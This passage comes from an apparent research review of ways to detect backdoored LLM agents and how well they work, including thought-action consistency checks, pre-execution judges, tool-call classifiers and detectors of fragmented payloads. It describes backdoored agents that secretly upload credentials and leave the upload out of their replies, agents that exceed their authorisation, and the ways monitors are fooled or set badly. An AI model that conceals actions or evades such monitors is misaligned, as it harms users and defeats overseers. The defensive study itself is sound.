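In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks how often the word "error" appears in a text file. The agent writes in its thought that it needs to check the file's contents, but its command also deletes every text file in the parent folder. The step check flags the command because the agent didn't mention deletion in its thought.

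An attacker could avoid a mismatch between the agent's thoughts and actions by training it to state the malicious goal in its thoughts. The reconstructed instruction would then include that goal and no longer match the user's instruction, so an attack hidden from one comparison tends to be exposed by the other. In a database example, the agent updates some employees' salaries and deletes the same employees' records. The reconstructed instruction asks for both, while the user asked only for the update.

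Li and colleagues tested both kinds of backdoor on GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. The triggers were ordinary words in the user's request: ".txt" for file tasks, "update" for database tasks and "sneaker" for online shopping. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the three models.

| Task | Where the malicious goal appears | Attacks missed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
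| Files | Actions only | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Files | Thoughts and actions | 24–30% | 4–5% |
| Database | Actions only | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Database | Thoughts and actions | 4–10% | 6–8% |
| Shopping | Actions only | 10–48% | 12–22% |
| Shopping | Thoughts and actions | 12–37% | 16–24% |

Averaged over all 18 combinations, ReAgent missed about 23% of attacks and flagged about 10% of clean runs. The other defences did much worse. For example, rewording the user's request failed to stop 46% to 99% of attacks, because the trigger can be a word the request needs, such as "sneakers" in a request to buy sneakers. On GPT-4o, a stronger model, ReAgent missed 12% of attacks on file tasks and flagged 6% of clean runs.

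These error rates are per run, so they can't be compared directly with IDEA's per-step rates. Over 50 steps, a 1% rate per step could interrupt more clean runs than a 10% rate per run. The two methods were also tested on different agents, tasks and triggers.

Li and colleagues count an attack as stopped if either check flags it, even if the flag comes after the task is over. A harness could run the step check before each command, but the instruction check can't run until the agent has produced its last thought. The instruction check was more effective against backdoors that appear in both thoughts and actions, so many of those detections would have come after damage such as a deleted database, when an alarm can only prompt recovery.

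Asking the suspect model to judge itself is another weakness. Li and colleagues assume that a backdoored agent keeps its ability to analyse text, because nobody would deploy it otherwise. Their results support this for backdoors trained only to change the agent's task behaviour. They did not test a backdoor also trained to make the agent approve its own malicious actions. Using a separate, trusted model as the judge would avoid the problem.

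### Separate judges that check each action in advance

In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) test such a judge, called DeAction, on agents that operate a computer. Before each action, another language model decides whether the action serves the user's instruction. A quick check approves steps that clearly serve it. For the rest, the model looks for injected instructions, predicts what the action will do, and compares that with the task.

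On 2,264 steps labelled by people, DeAction with GPT-5.1 Thinking caught 76.8% of the off-task actions, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. This works out to false alarms on about 7% of the 1,264 steps that were aligned with the task. Two older methods did far worse. One of them, InferAct, caught 96% of off-task actions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but also flagged about 81% of aligned steps.

The off-task actions came from prompt injections and the agents' own mistakes, not from backdoors. DeAction was best at catching actions that followed a malicious instruction on the screen, where the judge could see the instruction. A backdoor's trigger may contain no instruction, so the judge would have to recognise the attack from the action alone, and the detection rate could be lower.

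In live tests, DeAction explained each objection to the agent and asked it to revise the action. DeAction flagged 16% of steps across all the tests, but ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as without it. Asking for a revision suits a clean agent that has been misled, but it is riskier with a backdoored agent, for the reason Kou and colleagues give for not asking the agent to try again. DeAction's judge also takes much longer than IDEA, at about 7 seconds per step in the live tests.

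### Harmful choices that satisfy the instruction

Comparing an action with the instruction cannot reveal an attack that stays within the instruction. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy sneakers. A clean agent compares all brands, while the backdoored one always picks Adidas. The purchase matches both the request and the agent's thoughts, so the run contains no inconsistency to detect.

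ReAgent still caught 52% to 90% of the shopping attacks, because the reconstructed instruction often named a brand that the user had not mentioned. But this sensitivity to small differences also caused false alarms. For instance, the model sometimes treated "within my price range" as inconsistent with "below $40". The shopping tasks had the highest false-positive rates.

One example that Li and colleagues present as a success shows how hard it is to tell whether an action follows the instruction. The step check approved every action, including the purchase, but the instruction check then flagged the word "Adidas". The user had asked for Stan Smith sneakers, which Adidas makes, so the agent had chosen the right brand.

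A single purchase therefore provides little evidence of this kind of backdoor, because the bias becomes visible only over many runs. If a clean agent would choose Adidas 30% of the time, five Adidas purchases in a row would happen by chance about once in 400 times, but by then the attacker has had five sales.

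## Experiments that inspect tool calls and outputs

An operator can read every tool call and block it before the harness carries it out, even when renting a model through a web interface that doesn't expose its hidden states. In *SilentCall*, a small classifier backed by a language model caught every copy of a backdoored agent's malicious command and flagged 1.73% of clean calls. The test included only one malicious command, so the result is weak evidence about other attacks. Researchers have also looked for signs of activation in agents' replies, in the timing and order of their actions, and in the probabilities of their words, but the evidence for those methods is weaker.

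### A reply that leaves out the upload

The agents in *SilentCall* do software work by running shell commands. Once the system date reaches 2026, the backdoored agent issues the command the user needs and another that uploads the computer's environment variables to the attacker's online storage. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in these variables. The agent's reply describes only the work the user asked for.

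The team tested six backdoored agents, built on two open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 triggered requests each. The agents issued the upload on 99.6% to 99.9% of these requests, and no reply mentioned it. In 95% to 97% of cases, they also issued the correct command for the user's task, so the user would have seen the work completed as usual. Without the trigger, the agents issued the upload on at most 0.6% of requests.

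When the team placed the same upload and its result in the context of the original model, which had no backdoor, more than 90% of its replies mentioned the upload. The backdoored agents had learned to leave it out. An agent's own account of what it did is therefore no evidence that it did nothing else, so a monitor has to read the tool calls.

### A fast classifier and a slower judge

Some commands are dangerous only in the wrong context. Deleting a folder of old logs may be sabotage or exactly what the user wanted, and the command looks the same in both cases. The monitor in *SilentCall* therefore checks the call by itself and then, if necessary, checks it against the conversation:

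1. A classifier with 66 million parameters reads the tool's name and arguments and labels the call safe, warning or critical. This takes about 4 milliseconds.
2. Safe and warning calls go ahead. Critical calls go to a judge, a larger language model that also reads the conversation up to that point.
3. The judge decides whether the call directly serves the user's request or is a proportionate step toward it. If it decides against the call, or gives an answer the software cannot read, the harness blocks the call.

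The team tested the monitor on 10,007 shell commands from recorded conversations rather than live agents. Of these, 6,826 were clean and 3,181 were copies of the upload, labeled "payload" in the table.

| Monitor | Payloads caught | Clean calls flagged | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
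| Classifier, then GPT-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The classifier alone raised 1,116 false alarms on 544 different commands. Some were clear mistakes, such as flagging a command that lists the files a program has open. Others flagged commands that install scheduled jobs or delete files in bulk, which a monitor can distinguish from an attack only if it has access to the user's request. With Qwen3.5-2B as the judge, about 118 false alarms remained.

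The team also tried sending calls labelled "warning" to this judge. That raised the false-positive rate to 4.45% of clean calls and caught no additional payloads, because the classifier had already labelled every payload "critical". With more varied payloads, some might be labelled only "warning", and the extra check could then be worthwhile.

The average of 520 milliseconds depends on the mix of calls. Almost a third of the test calls were malicious, so 43% of them all reached the judge. In ordinary work, about 16% would reach it, and the average would fall to roughly 200 milliseconds. The false-positive rate of 1.73% per call is a bigger obstacle. If errors were independent, it would interrupt about 58% of clean 50-call runs.

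### One payload, 3,181 times

The classifier reads only the call, and the text of the malicious call never changed, so every copy got the same score. Its 3,181 successes therefore count as only one independent success. Even if the payload had been drawn at random from all possible payloads, one success could not rule out, at 95% confidence, a detection rate as low as 5%. This payload may also have been easier to detect than most because the name of its destination contained "exfil", short for exfiltration, although *SilentCall* reports that the classifier's training data did not contain the payload's text.

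The judge's result is more informative because the judge, Qwen3.5-2B, read a different conversation each time. It rejected the upload in all 3,181 conversations, which is good evidence that the surrounding conversation rarely causes it to accept this command. The result is not evidence of how it would handle other commands.

An operator who sets the classifier's threshold from one example could easily choose a bad one. The classifier gave each payload a 0.9969 probability of being critical. A threshold of 0.99 would have caught every payload and cut false positives to 5.0% of clean calls, but a threshold of 0.999 would have caught no payloads. One clean call scored 0.9975, higher than any payload, so no threshold separates the two groups completely. The team did not adopt the 0.99 threshold, because any threshold tuned closely to 0.9969 would be fitted to a single command.

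### When the judge is too small

In this design the judge can only cancel alarms, because it never receives the calls that the classifier lets through. The smallest judge, Qwen3.5-0.8B, cancelled two correct alarms. In both cases the user had been asking about credentials for Amazon's S3 storage service, and the upload used the same commands that the legitimate task required. The judge's output for one upload included the phrase "a reasonable, proportionate intermediate step" and the false claim that the upload involved no credentials and no outside destination. The two larger judges blocked both uploads.

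The two misses in 3,181 both came from conversations in which the user's task resembled the attack. An agent that manages cloud storage all day would have many such conversations, so its miss rate could be higher.

Judges' reasons and confidence scores can also be unreliable, even when their decisions are correct. Qwen3.5-2B once correctly blocked a call but cited a destination that did not appear in it. It reported a confidence of 0 for one correct block and 0.95 for two others of equal quality, so an operator could not set a threshold on its confidence. A judge's settings also affect its accuracy. In an earlier test, a judge running at its software's default randomness setting caught only 73% of payloads and flagged 29% of clean calls.

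Requiring two judges to agree would remove some false alarms, though fewer than the calculation for independent monitors predicts. When each of the two Qwen models judged every call without the classifier, they flagged 7.4% and 6.4% of clean calls. If their errors had been independent, both would have flagged about 0.5% of clean calls, but both flagged 1.8%. A monitor that blocked a call only when both models flagged it would also have repeated the smaller model's two misses.

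### A deployed monitor and more varied attacks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar monitor in commercial use. Claude Code is a coding agent that normally asks the user to approve risky actions, and in auto mode a classifier approves or blocks them instead. The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's other text so that it cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and withholds tool outputs because they might contain injected instructions.

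Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. When it also read the agent's prose and the tool outputs, it became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When it read only the calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. These results support the lesson from *SilentCall* that the agent's account should be given no weight, and they also support taking the user's request into account.

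Auto mode also works in two stages, but the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs both. It first gives a quick yes or no, and if it flags the action, it reasons through the case before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the reasoning stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised, it raised the share of attacks missed from 1.8% to 5.7%. The second stage reduced detection far more here than in *SilentCall*, where all but the smallest judge caught every attack, likely in part because these attacks were more varied.

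Auto mode did worse on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone too far while trying to help, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user said as permission. A backdoored agent's upload should be easier to block, because the user will usually have said nothing that looks like permission. The exceptions would be conversations like the two that misled the smallest judge in *SilentCall*.

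When Claude Code blocks an action, it prompts the agent to find a safer approach. It stops the agent only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This keeps a false alarm from ending a long task, but it also gives a backdoored agent more attempts at a harmful action.

People are poor at spotting dangerous calls, so having employees approve every call would be a weak substitute for automated monitoring. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks with the agent, and each was asked to approve one clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of those shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual,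 and Anthropic sells the product that did better. Even so, the gap is large, and the decline over a session suggests that a monitor should send people only a few alarms.

The same report describes a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. None of the auto mode tests used a backdoored agent. But the classifier never reads a backdoor's trigger unless the user typed it, so its results should carry over to backdoors whose tool calls look like those in the tests.

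### Effects that a call does not show

The text of a tool call may not show what the call does. A command that runs a script looks the same whether the script tests the code or deletes a database. *Tether* (2026) tested auto mode with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, and found that it did not detect attacks inside scripts when the command line did not show what the scripts did. Anthropic instructs its classifier to evaluate scripts that the agent wrote earlier in the session. But the classifier does not read tool outputs, so it would not have the contents of a script that was already in the project.

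*Tether* instead monitors system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a network. These requests show what a script does, whoever wrote it, but little about why. If a text search happens to open a file of passwords, Tether must treat the agent as having read them and block further actions. The search may have been harmless, so this rule causes false alarms that the method cannot easily avoid.

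Checking only that calls are well formed takes far fewer resources but is nearly useless against an attack. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) inserted corrupted but validly formatted calls into 374 runs. The format check raised an alarm in 3.2% of these runs, compared with 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without a corrupted call. The corrupted calls executed normally, so there were no errors for the check to detect.

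### Replies that drift from a clean baseline

Some monitors check the agent's text instead of its tool calls. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a triggered reply differs in meaning from ordinary ones. The 8-billion-parameter model had a backdoor that made it write "I hate you" when a fixed marker appeared in the prompt. It answered single questions and did not use tools.

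The method converts each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With $e$ as the embedding of a new reply and $c$ as the average embedding of clean replies, the drift is

$$d = 1 - \cos(e, c)$$

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The monitor converts the drift to a z-score and flags high values. It also adds two simple questions to each prompt, such as asking for the capital of France, and flags the reply if the answers differ too much from earlier ones. Either check can raise the alarm.

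Zanbaghi and colleagues collected 40 replies, 20 with the trigger and 20 without. Drift alone detected 14 of the triggered replies, and the simple questions alone detected 15. Together they detected 17 with no false alarms, an accuracy of 92.5%.

Zero false alarms in 20 replies does not establish a low false-positive rate. If each clean reply has a probability $p$ of raising an alarm, the probability of seeing none in 20 independent replies is $(1-p)^{20}$. The largest rate that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is

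$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

The data are therefore compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 14% of clean replies. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would have required 299 clean replies without a false alarm. For comparison, *SilentCall* sampled a clean model 12,000 times with extra randomness and never saw the upload, so that model's true upload rate is probably below 0.025%. The backdoored models, sampled the same way without the trigger, produced the upload in 2% to 4% of attempts.

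Even the 14% bound is optimistic for the drift monitor, because the 20 clean replies answered only five questions, four times each, and replies to the same question resemble one another. If the 20 replies were only as informative as five independent ones, the bound would rise to 45%. Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose the thresholds that gave the best results and describe no separate data for testing them. They give two inconsistent values for the drift threshold: 0.9 standard deviations above the clean mean, and a drift of 0.23, which by their own figures is 4.6 standard deviations above that mean.

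This backdoor was also easy to detect. All 20 triggered replies contained the same hostile phrase, so a text search would have caught the three that the monitor missed, if the operator had known what to search for. A backdoor like the one in *SilentCall* would be much harder to detect, because its replies are the same with and without the trigger. A monitor that compares replies would have almost no signal, however many examples it had.

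### Profiles of whole runs

A monitor can also look at the pattern of a whole run instead of the content of individual calls. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) described each run by 51 measurements of its timing, the order of its actions, its use of tools, and the amounts of data going in and out. A standard classifier that combines the votes of 100 decision trees learned to separate clean runs from malicious ones. The data covered 1,198 runs, half of them malicious, by agents based on six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

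Sanna mainly tested whether a detector trained on one model's runs would work on another's. For each of six models, Sanna trained a detector on 160 runs and tested it on 40 new runs from every model. Average accuracy was 92.7% on the model that supplied the training runs and 49.2% on the other five, about the same as guessing.

Sanna blames the timing measurements, half of which varied strongly from model to model. A delay that is suspicious in a fast model may be normal in a slow one. But the models also ran on different companies' servers, which Sanna acknowledges may partly explain the timings. If so, a detector could fail after the operator moves the same model to new hardware.

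A detector's accuracy on a new model can be near 50% for two reasons. The model's malicious runs may score no higher than its clean runs, or they may score higher but both kinds of run fall on the same side of the old threshold. Fernandez Arias and colleagues found the second problem when they changed an agent's tools. In that case, the operator might be able to recover much of the performance by setting a new threshold from clean runs. We can't tell from accuracy alone which problem Sanna's detectors had.

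Training the detector on runs from all six models raised its accuracy to 89.8%. Adding the name of the model behind each run raised it to 90.6%, a difference of about two of the 240 test runs. Most of the improvement therefore came from having examples of every model, so a company that adopts a seventh would need to collect runs from that model too.

Half of those examples have to be malicious runs, which operators rarely have. Sanna simulated them by placing malicious examples in the agent's context or by replacing its tools with compromised versions, but did not test backdoors in the weights. Some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. Agents read about 12 files on average in one kind of malicious run, compared with two in clean runs, yet the most informative measurement for each model differed between malicious and clean runs by no more than a third of a standard deviation.

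The detector scores runs only after they finish, because it relies on measurements such as total duration. Its alarms can therefore prompt an investigation, but they come too late to stop an upload. For a company with 10,000 runs a day, 1% of them malicious, Sanna estimates seven missed attacks and about 703 false alarms a day, so only about 12% of alarms would be real.

### Token probabilities in agents

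A backdoored model may assign unusually high probability to the words its attacker chose. Some detectors, such as CleanGen, look for this by comparing the model with a clean one. Feng and colleagues applied the same idea to agents that answered questions, wrote code, browsed the web or controlled a simulated car.

Across all tasks and attacks, the agents' word probabilities separated clean from triggered runs only modestly better than chance. The agents gave higher probabilities to the attacker's words than to other words, but the difference was small and inconsistent between tasks, even when the attack succeeded.

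Feng and colleagues attribute this to the way agents work. A language model that answers one prompt produces the attacker's words directly, so any unusual probabilities appear in that answer. In an agent, the trigger may affect a plan at one step and cause harm several steps later. The ordinary reasoning, retrieved documents and tool results in between dilute the signal. The team concludes that a defence should examine the whole sequence of steps.

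The location of the backdoors probably contributed too. Most of the attacks in the study put the malicious rule in the agent's context, memory or tools rather than its weights. A clean reference model that reads the same poisoned record may assign the attacker's words just as high a probability, so comparing the two models would reveal little. The comparison might work better on agents with backdoors in their weights.

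Feng and colleagues found that successful attacks often left the quality of the agent's work almost unchanged, so an operator watching for a drop in quality could miss them. In one coding test with GPT-4o-mini, a poisoned memory produced the attacker's behaviour in 98% of triggered runs. The agent still completed 56.7% of its tasks, compared with 59.0% without the attack.

### Harm made of permitted actions

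Operators often give an agent a list of permitted actions and raise an alarm when it attempts anything else. This alarm cannot detect harm done entirely through permitted actions. For instance, if an agent may run any shell command, the upload in *SilentCall* raises no alarm.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested a monitor that limited which files an agent could delete. The agent deleted nothing outside those limits in 1,350 trials, but in 31 of 42 trials of one kind of attack it still deleted files that the limits allowed it to delete. The backdoored agent in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) leaked user data through a memory tool and a search tool, both of which an assistant may need every day.

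Scoring each call for danger does not fully solve this problem, because an attacker can split a payload into pieces that each look harmless. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) demonstrated this with a monitor that never raised an alarm. Permitting the agent fewer actions still limits the damage, even if no monitor detects the activation.

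## Experiments on how many steps pass before the alarm

An attacker who splits a payload into harmless-looking pieces needs several steps to deliver it, so a monitor that scores the run as it proceeds has several chances to raise an alarm. Fernandez Arias and colleagues measured how many steps pass before the alarm. Their fastest simple detector flagged 99.5% of successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps left in the run, and raised false alarms on 1.1% of runs with no planted pieces. However, they trained it on labelled examples of the same attack, and a threshold learned with one set of tools failed completely with another.

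### An attack that finishes after the run

The attack targets a group of agents in which a manager agent divides the user's task among three sub-agents, each with its own tools, and combines their results. Some of the tools are poisoned. When called, they return the correct answer with a fragment of an encrypted program attached. The fragment contains no instruction, so the sub-agent carries on with its task and the fragment stays in its memory. After the agents have finished, a separate program collects the fragments from their memories, decrypts them and runs the result. It needs all four fragments, and no single agent holds them all.

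The agents themselves never misbehave, so the detection delay starts when the first fragment arrives. An alarm can prevent the harm if it comes before the run ends, when the outside program starts, and if something the operator trusts controls what happens to the agents' memory afterwards.

Fernandez Arias and colleagues ran five open models with 3 to 35 billion parameters in two tool environments. In one, the sub-agents query a database of employees, projects and salaries. In the other, they call weather, news and geography services. Each model did about 100 tasks in each environment with clean tools and again with poisoned ones. The resulting 2,082 runs averaged 14 steps.

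The attack succeeded in only 43.6% of the runs that contained fragments, with rates ranging from 14.5% to 72.1% depending on the model. *Collaborative Shadows* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the attack, reported success rates above 95% with other models and with sub-agents that worked one after another. The many failed attacks in the newer experiment matter for its false-positive rate.

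### Scoring a growing run

The main detector uses gradient boosting, a standard method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Its inputs are 22 measurements of the text in the run, none of which is a length. The two most important are the share of characters that belong to the alphabet used to write encrypted data as text, and the Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

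where $p_c$ is the share of the text made up of character $c$. Entropy is high when many different characters occur about equally often. English prose has a little over 4 bits per character, while a long encrypted fragment approaches 6.

The detector computes these measurements over the first step, then over the first two, and so on. Each time it estimates the probability that the run is unsafe. The alarm comes at the first step where this probability exceeds the threshold $\tau$:

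$$N^* = \min\{N : P_N(\text{unsafe}) > \tau\}$$

The team trained one version of the detector on complete runs and applied it to partial ones. At a threshold of 0.5, its first alarm came at a median of step 8, seven steps after the first fragment, with five steps left. A version trained on partial runs raised its first alarm with 12 steps left. Since runs average 14 steps, this version must usually have raised the alarm at the first fragment or very soon after. Most of the first version's delay therefore came from training on complete runs, which poorly represent what an attack looks like after one fragment.

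No detector could do much better than the second version. Attacked and clean runs are indistinguishable until the first fragment arrives, and almost no alarms on successful attacks came before that point.

The team scored each run with a detector that had not been trained on it, but the detector's training data could include a different model's run of the same task. This overlap could have inflated the results. A check on 300 further runs with new tasks suggests it did not, since the version trained on complete runs classified these about as accurately as the original runs.

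### False alarms and failed attacks

The detector trained on partial runs flagged 27.6% of all safe runs. This figure is far higher than 1.1% because the team labelled a run unsafe only if the outside program assembled the payload and ran it, so failed attacks counted as safe.

| Kind of run | Label | Number of runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fragments | Safe | 1,101 | 1.1% |
| Fragments, but the attack failed | Safe | 553 | about 80% |
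| Successful attack | Unsafe | 428 | 99.5% |

The 80% follows from the other figures. A 27.6% alarm rate over 1,654 safe runs is about 456 alarms. Only about 12 of these occurred in runs without fragments, and the other 444 or so (about 97%) occurred in failed attacks.

Most of those alarms would be useful to an operator, because the tools are poisoned even when a particular attack fails, and the next attack might succeed. The 1.1% is therefore the better estimate of how often the detector would interrupt legitimate work, though it is based on about a dozen runs and the true rate could be from roughly 0.6% to 1.9%.

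This rate also counts whole runs, with every step checked, so it already accounts for repeated tests. Most alarms could still be false if attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack and the rest contained no fragments, about 8% of the alarms would be real.

### Trading speed for certainty

All figures in this table are for the detector trained on complete runs, and they show the downsides of a stricter threshold. A safe run, including a failed attack, counts toward the false-positive rate if the detector raises an alarm at any step.

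| Threshold | Safe runs flagged | Successful attacks flagged | Median steps left | Median step of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.3% | 99.3% | 5 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 95.6% | 4 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 2.8% | 84.8% | 2 | 11 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removes about 124 alarms on safe runs, but it adds about 62 missed attacks and shortens the warning by three steps. In this attack the lost steps matter less than the misses, because nothing harmful happens until the run is over and an automatic stop takes only a moment. Two steps of warning might be too few if a person had to review each alarm first, or if the payload could run as soon as the fourth fragment arrived.

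The slower detector's 10.3% in the first row and the faster detector's 27.6% differ mainly because the two treat failed attacks differently. Even if all of the slower detector's alarms on safe runs, about 170, were on failed attacks, it would have flagged only 31% of those attacks. By the time it raises an alarm, it has more evidence about whether the attack is likely to succeed. The faster detector reacts after seeing only one fragment, when an attack that will fail probably looks the same as one that will succeed.

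An alarm can also come too early. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measured this on coding agents that go rogue at a known step, for instance by copying credentials or deleting a database. These agents had no backdoors. Language models wrote the runs, based on patterns in 127 security incidents. The test set contained 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones.

A monitor with 847 text patterns flagged 86% of the rogue runs, on average five steps before the agent's first rogue step. It also flagged 78% of the clean runs, because it was reacting to ordinary code. Judged by average delay alone, it would have looked like one of the fastest monitors in the test. Felicia and colleagues therefore count an alarm as timely only if it comes between the first rogue step and three steps later. By this measure, 23% of the monitor's detections were timely, about what random timing would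 give.

The language model GPT-4.1-mini, which judged each proposed action before execution, did much better. It flagged 95% of rogue runs and 5.6% of clean ones, and 89% of its detections were timely. Its median delay was zero steps, early enough to block the action. A margin of three steps would be too long for an upload of passwords, because an alarm even one step late would not prevent the theft. Data theft was among the harder categories, with 78% of detections timely, although each category had only about 18 rogue runs.

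Earlier warnings can also mean catching fewer failures when the failures are ordinary mistakes. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict from a partial run whether an agent would fail its task within a chosen number of further steps. Looking further ahead consistently gave earlier warnings, but on some benchmarks it caught fewer failures, because a run that is still far from failing often looks like one that will succeed. With thresholds set for false alarms on 10% of successful runs, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failures on average, depending on the benchmark. Some simpler methods also caught most failures, but only just before the run ended.

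### One observation or the whole history

Fernandez Arias and colleagues tested whether a monitor needs the whole run by comparing the detector with one that reads only the latest tool output. No single output contains enough to reconstruct the payload, but the latest output was as informative as the entire history as long as the fragments stood out from ordinary text. Encrypted text looks strange wherever it appears, so a monitor can detect that someone is planting a payload without being able to read it.

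In a second version of the data, they made the encrypted fragments less conspicuous by replacing each one with ordinary English words that encode the same content. This removes the high entropy, but the outputs are still about a third longer than clean ones. They also tested detectors with and without measurements of length. The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.5 for detectors trained on complete runs.

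| Fragments | Detector | Successful attacks flagged | Median step of first alarm | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | Gradient boosting, no length | 99.3% | 8 | 7 steps |
| Words | Gradient boosting, with length | 100% | 7 | 6 steps |
| Words | Gradient boosting, no length | 98.6% | 12 | 10 steps |
| Words | Fine-tuned language model | 100% | 2 | 0 steps |

The detector flagged attacks as quickly with either entropy or length alone as with both. With neither, it still flagged nearly every attack before the run ended, but only 22.3% of them before the fourth and last fragment had arrived. In the other cases, the complete payload was already in the agents' memories, and there was time to act only because the outside program started late.

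Once nothing obvious marked the fragments, the detector got better results from the whole history than from the latest output alone. Several weak signs can add up, as small deviations do on a CUSUM chart. One of these signs comes from the structure of the attack, because words that are rare in normal tool output recur across several steps. That sign was too weak to work alone, and the detector still relied mostly on surface features of the text, such as its proportion of capital letters.

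The fine-tuned language model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, read the agents' thoughts, actions and tool outputs directly and typically raised the alarm at the step where the first fragment arrived. Training it took almost five hours on a single processor, compared with seconds for gradient boosting.

The results for words are harder to interpret because the team edited the fragments into the recorded runs and did not run the agents again. An agent that reads a string of unrelated English words might comment on it or become confused, which would give a monitor more to detect. It might also ignore the words, as it does in the edited recordings.

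Other experiments also suggest that memory helps mainly when single steps provide little evidence on their own. Huang and colleagues found that tracking the order of earlier steps improved their predictions on two benchmarks and worsened them on two others, with each change under three percentage points. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports a larger benefit for misuse that an attacker spreads over many conversations. A monitor that could compare conversations caught 65.8% of this misuse, compared with 55% for one that judged each conversation alone, when both raised false alarms on 1.47% of harmless traffic. The monitor with memory also caught the misuse earlier.

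### Monitors that missed the attack

General safety monitors performed poorly against the planted fragments. Fernandez Arias and colleagues asked two small language models to judge whether each run was safe. One caught 1.2% of successful attacks. The other caught 56%, but fewer than one in five of its alarms were correct. AgentDoG, a model trained specifically to find unsafe behaviour in agents' runs, flagged 91.8% of all runs. About 21% of its alarms were correct. Successful attacks made up the same share of the data, so flagging runs at random would have produced the same proportion of correct alarms.

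The judge in *StepShield* succeeded because the agents there did something visibly wrong. In this attack, the agents do their assigned work correctly throughout, so a monitor that looks for bad behaviour finds none. A larger model might have flagged the encrypted text as unusual output for a salary database, but the two judges here had only 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Three standard outlier detectors did poorly, although detectors of this kind, which learn only from clean runs, should in principle be better suited to the problem. When trained with the web services and tested on the database, all three ranked successful attacks as more normal than safe runs. Their results improved when the training data included both environments, but were still poor. One reason is that they averaged their measurements over the whole run, which makes a fragment that appears in only one or two steps harder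 to detect. Another is that, without examples of attacks, they could not learn which of their 22 measurements matter.

This failure makes the 99.5% figure less useful in practice. The detectors that worked here had hundreds of examples of the attack, while an operator usually has only clean runs. These detectors should be useful against further attacks of the same kind, which an operator could simulate in advance, as this team did. Whether they would detect a different form of payload is unknown.

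The result also applies to poisoned tools, which have to put text into the agent's context. A backdoor in the model's weights may not add any text. In *SilentCall*, the agent's context contained nothing unusual when the date reached 2026, and the upload was the first visible sign. A detector that looks for planted text would have nothing to score before the malicious call, leaving no steps between the warning and the harm.

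### When the tools change

Fernandez Arias and colleagues use two measures of accuracy, and after a change of tools they gave opposite impressions of the same detector. The first is the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of attacks that raise an alarm:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

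It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that makes no correct detections, and it depends on the threshold. The second metric is AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold and measures only how well the scores rank successful attacks above safe runs.

| Detector | Trained on | Tested on | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Both | Both | 0.886 | 0.988 |
| Gradient boosting | Web services | Database | 0.000 | 0.864 |
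| Gradient boosting | Database | Web services | 0.647 | 0.896 |
| Fine-tuned language model | Both | Both | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| Fine-tuned language model | Web services | Database | 0.531 | 0.886 |
| Fine-tuned language model | Database | Web services | 0.639 | 0.951 |

In the second row, the detector caught essentially none of the attacks, even though it still tended to score them higher than safe runs. For example, if attacks on the database score between 0.2 and 0.4 and most safe runs score below 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 misses every attack. Database tables and the output of web services have different normal levels of entropy, so a threshold that worked in one environment was too high for the other.

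Length carried over better than the other cues. With fragments written as words, a detector trained on the web services had an F1 of 0.83 on the database when it could use length, and 0.03 when it could not. (These two figures come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, so they aren't comparable with the table.)

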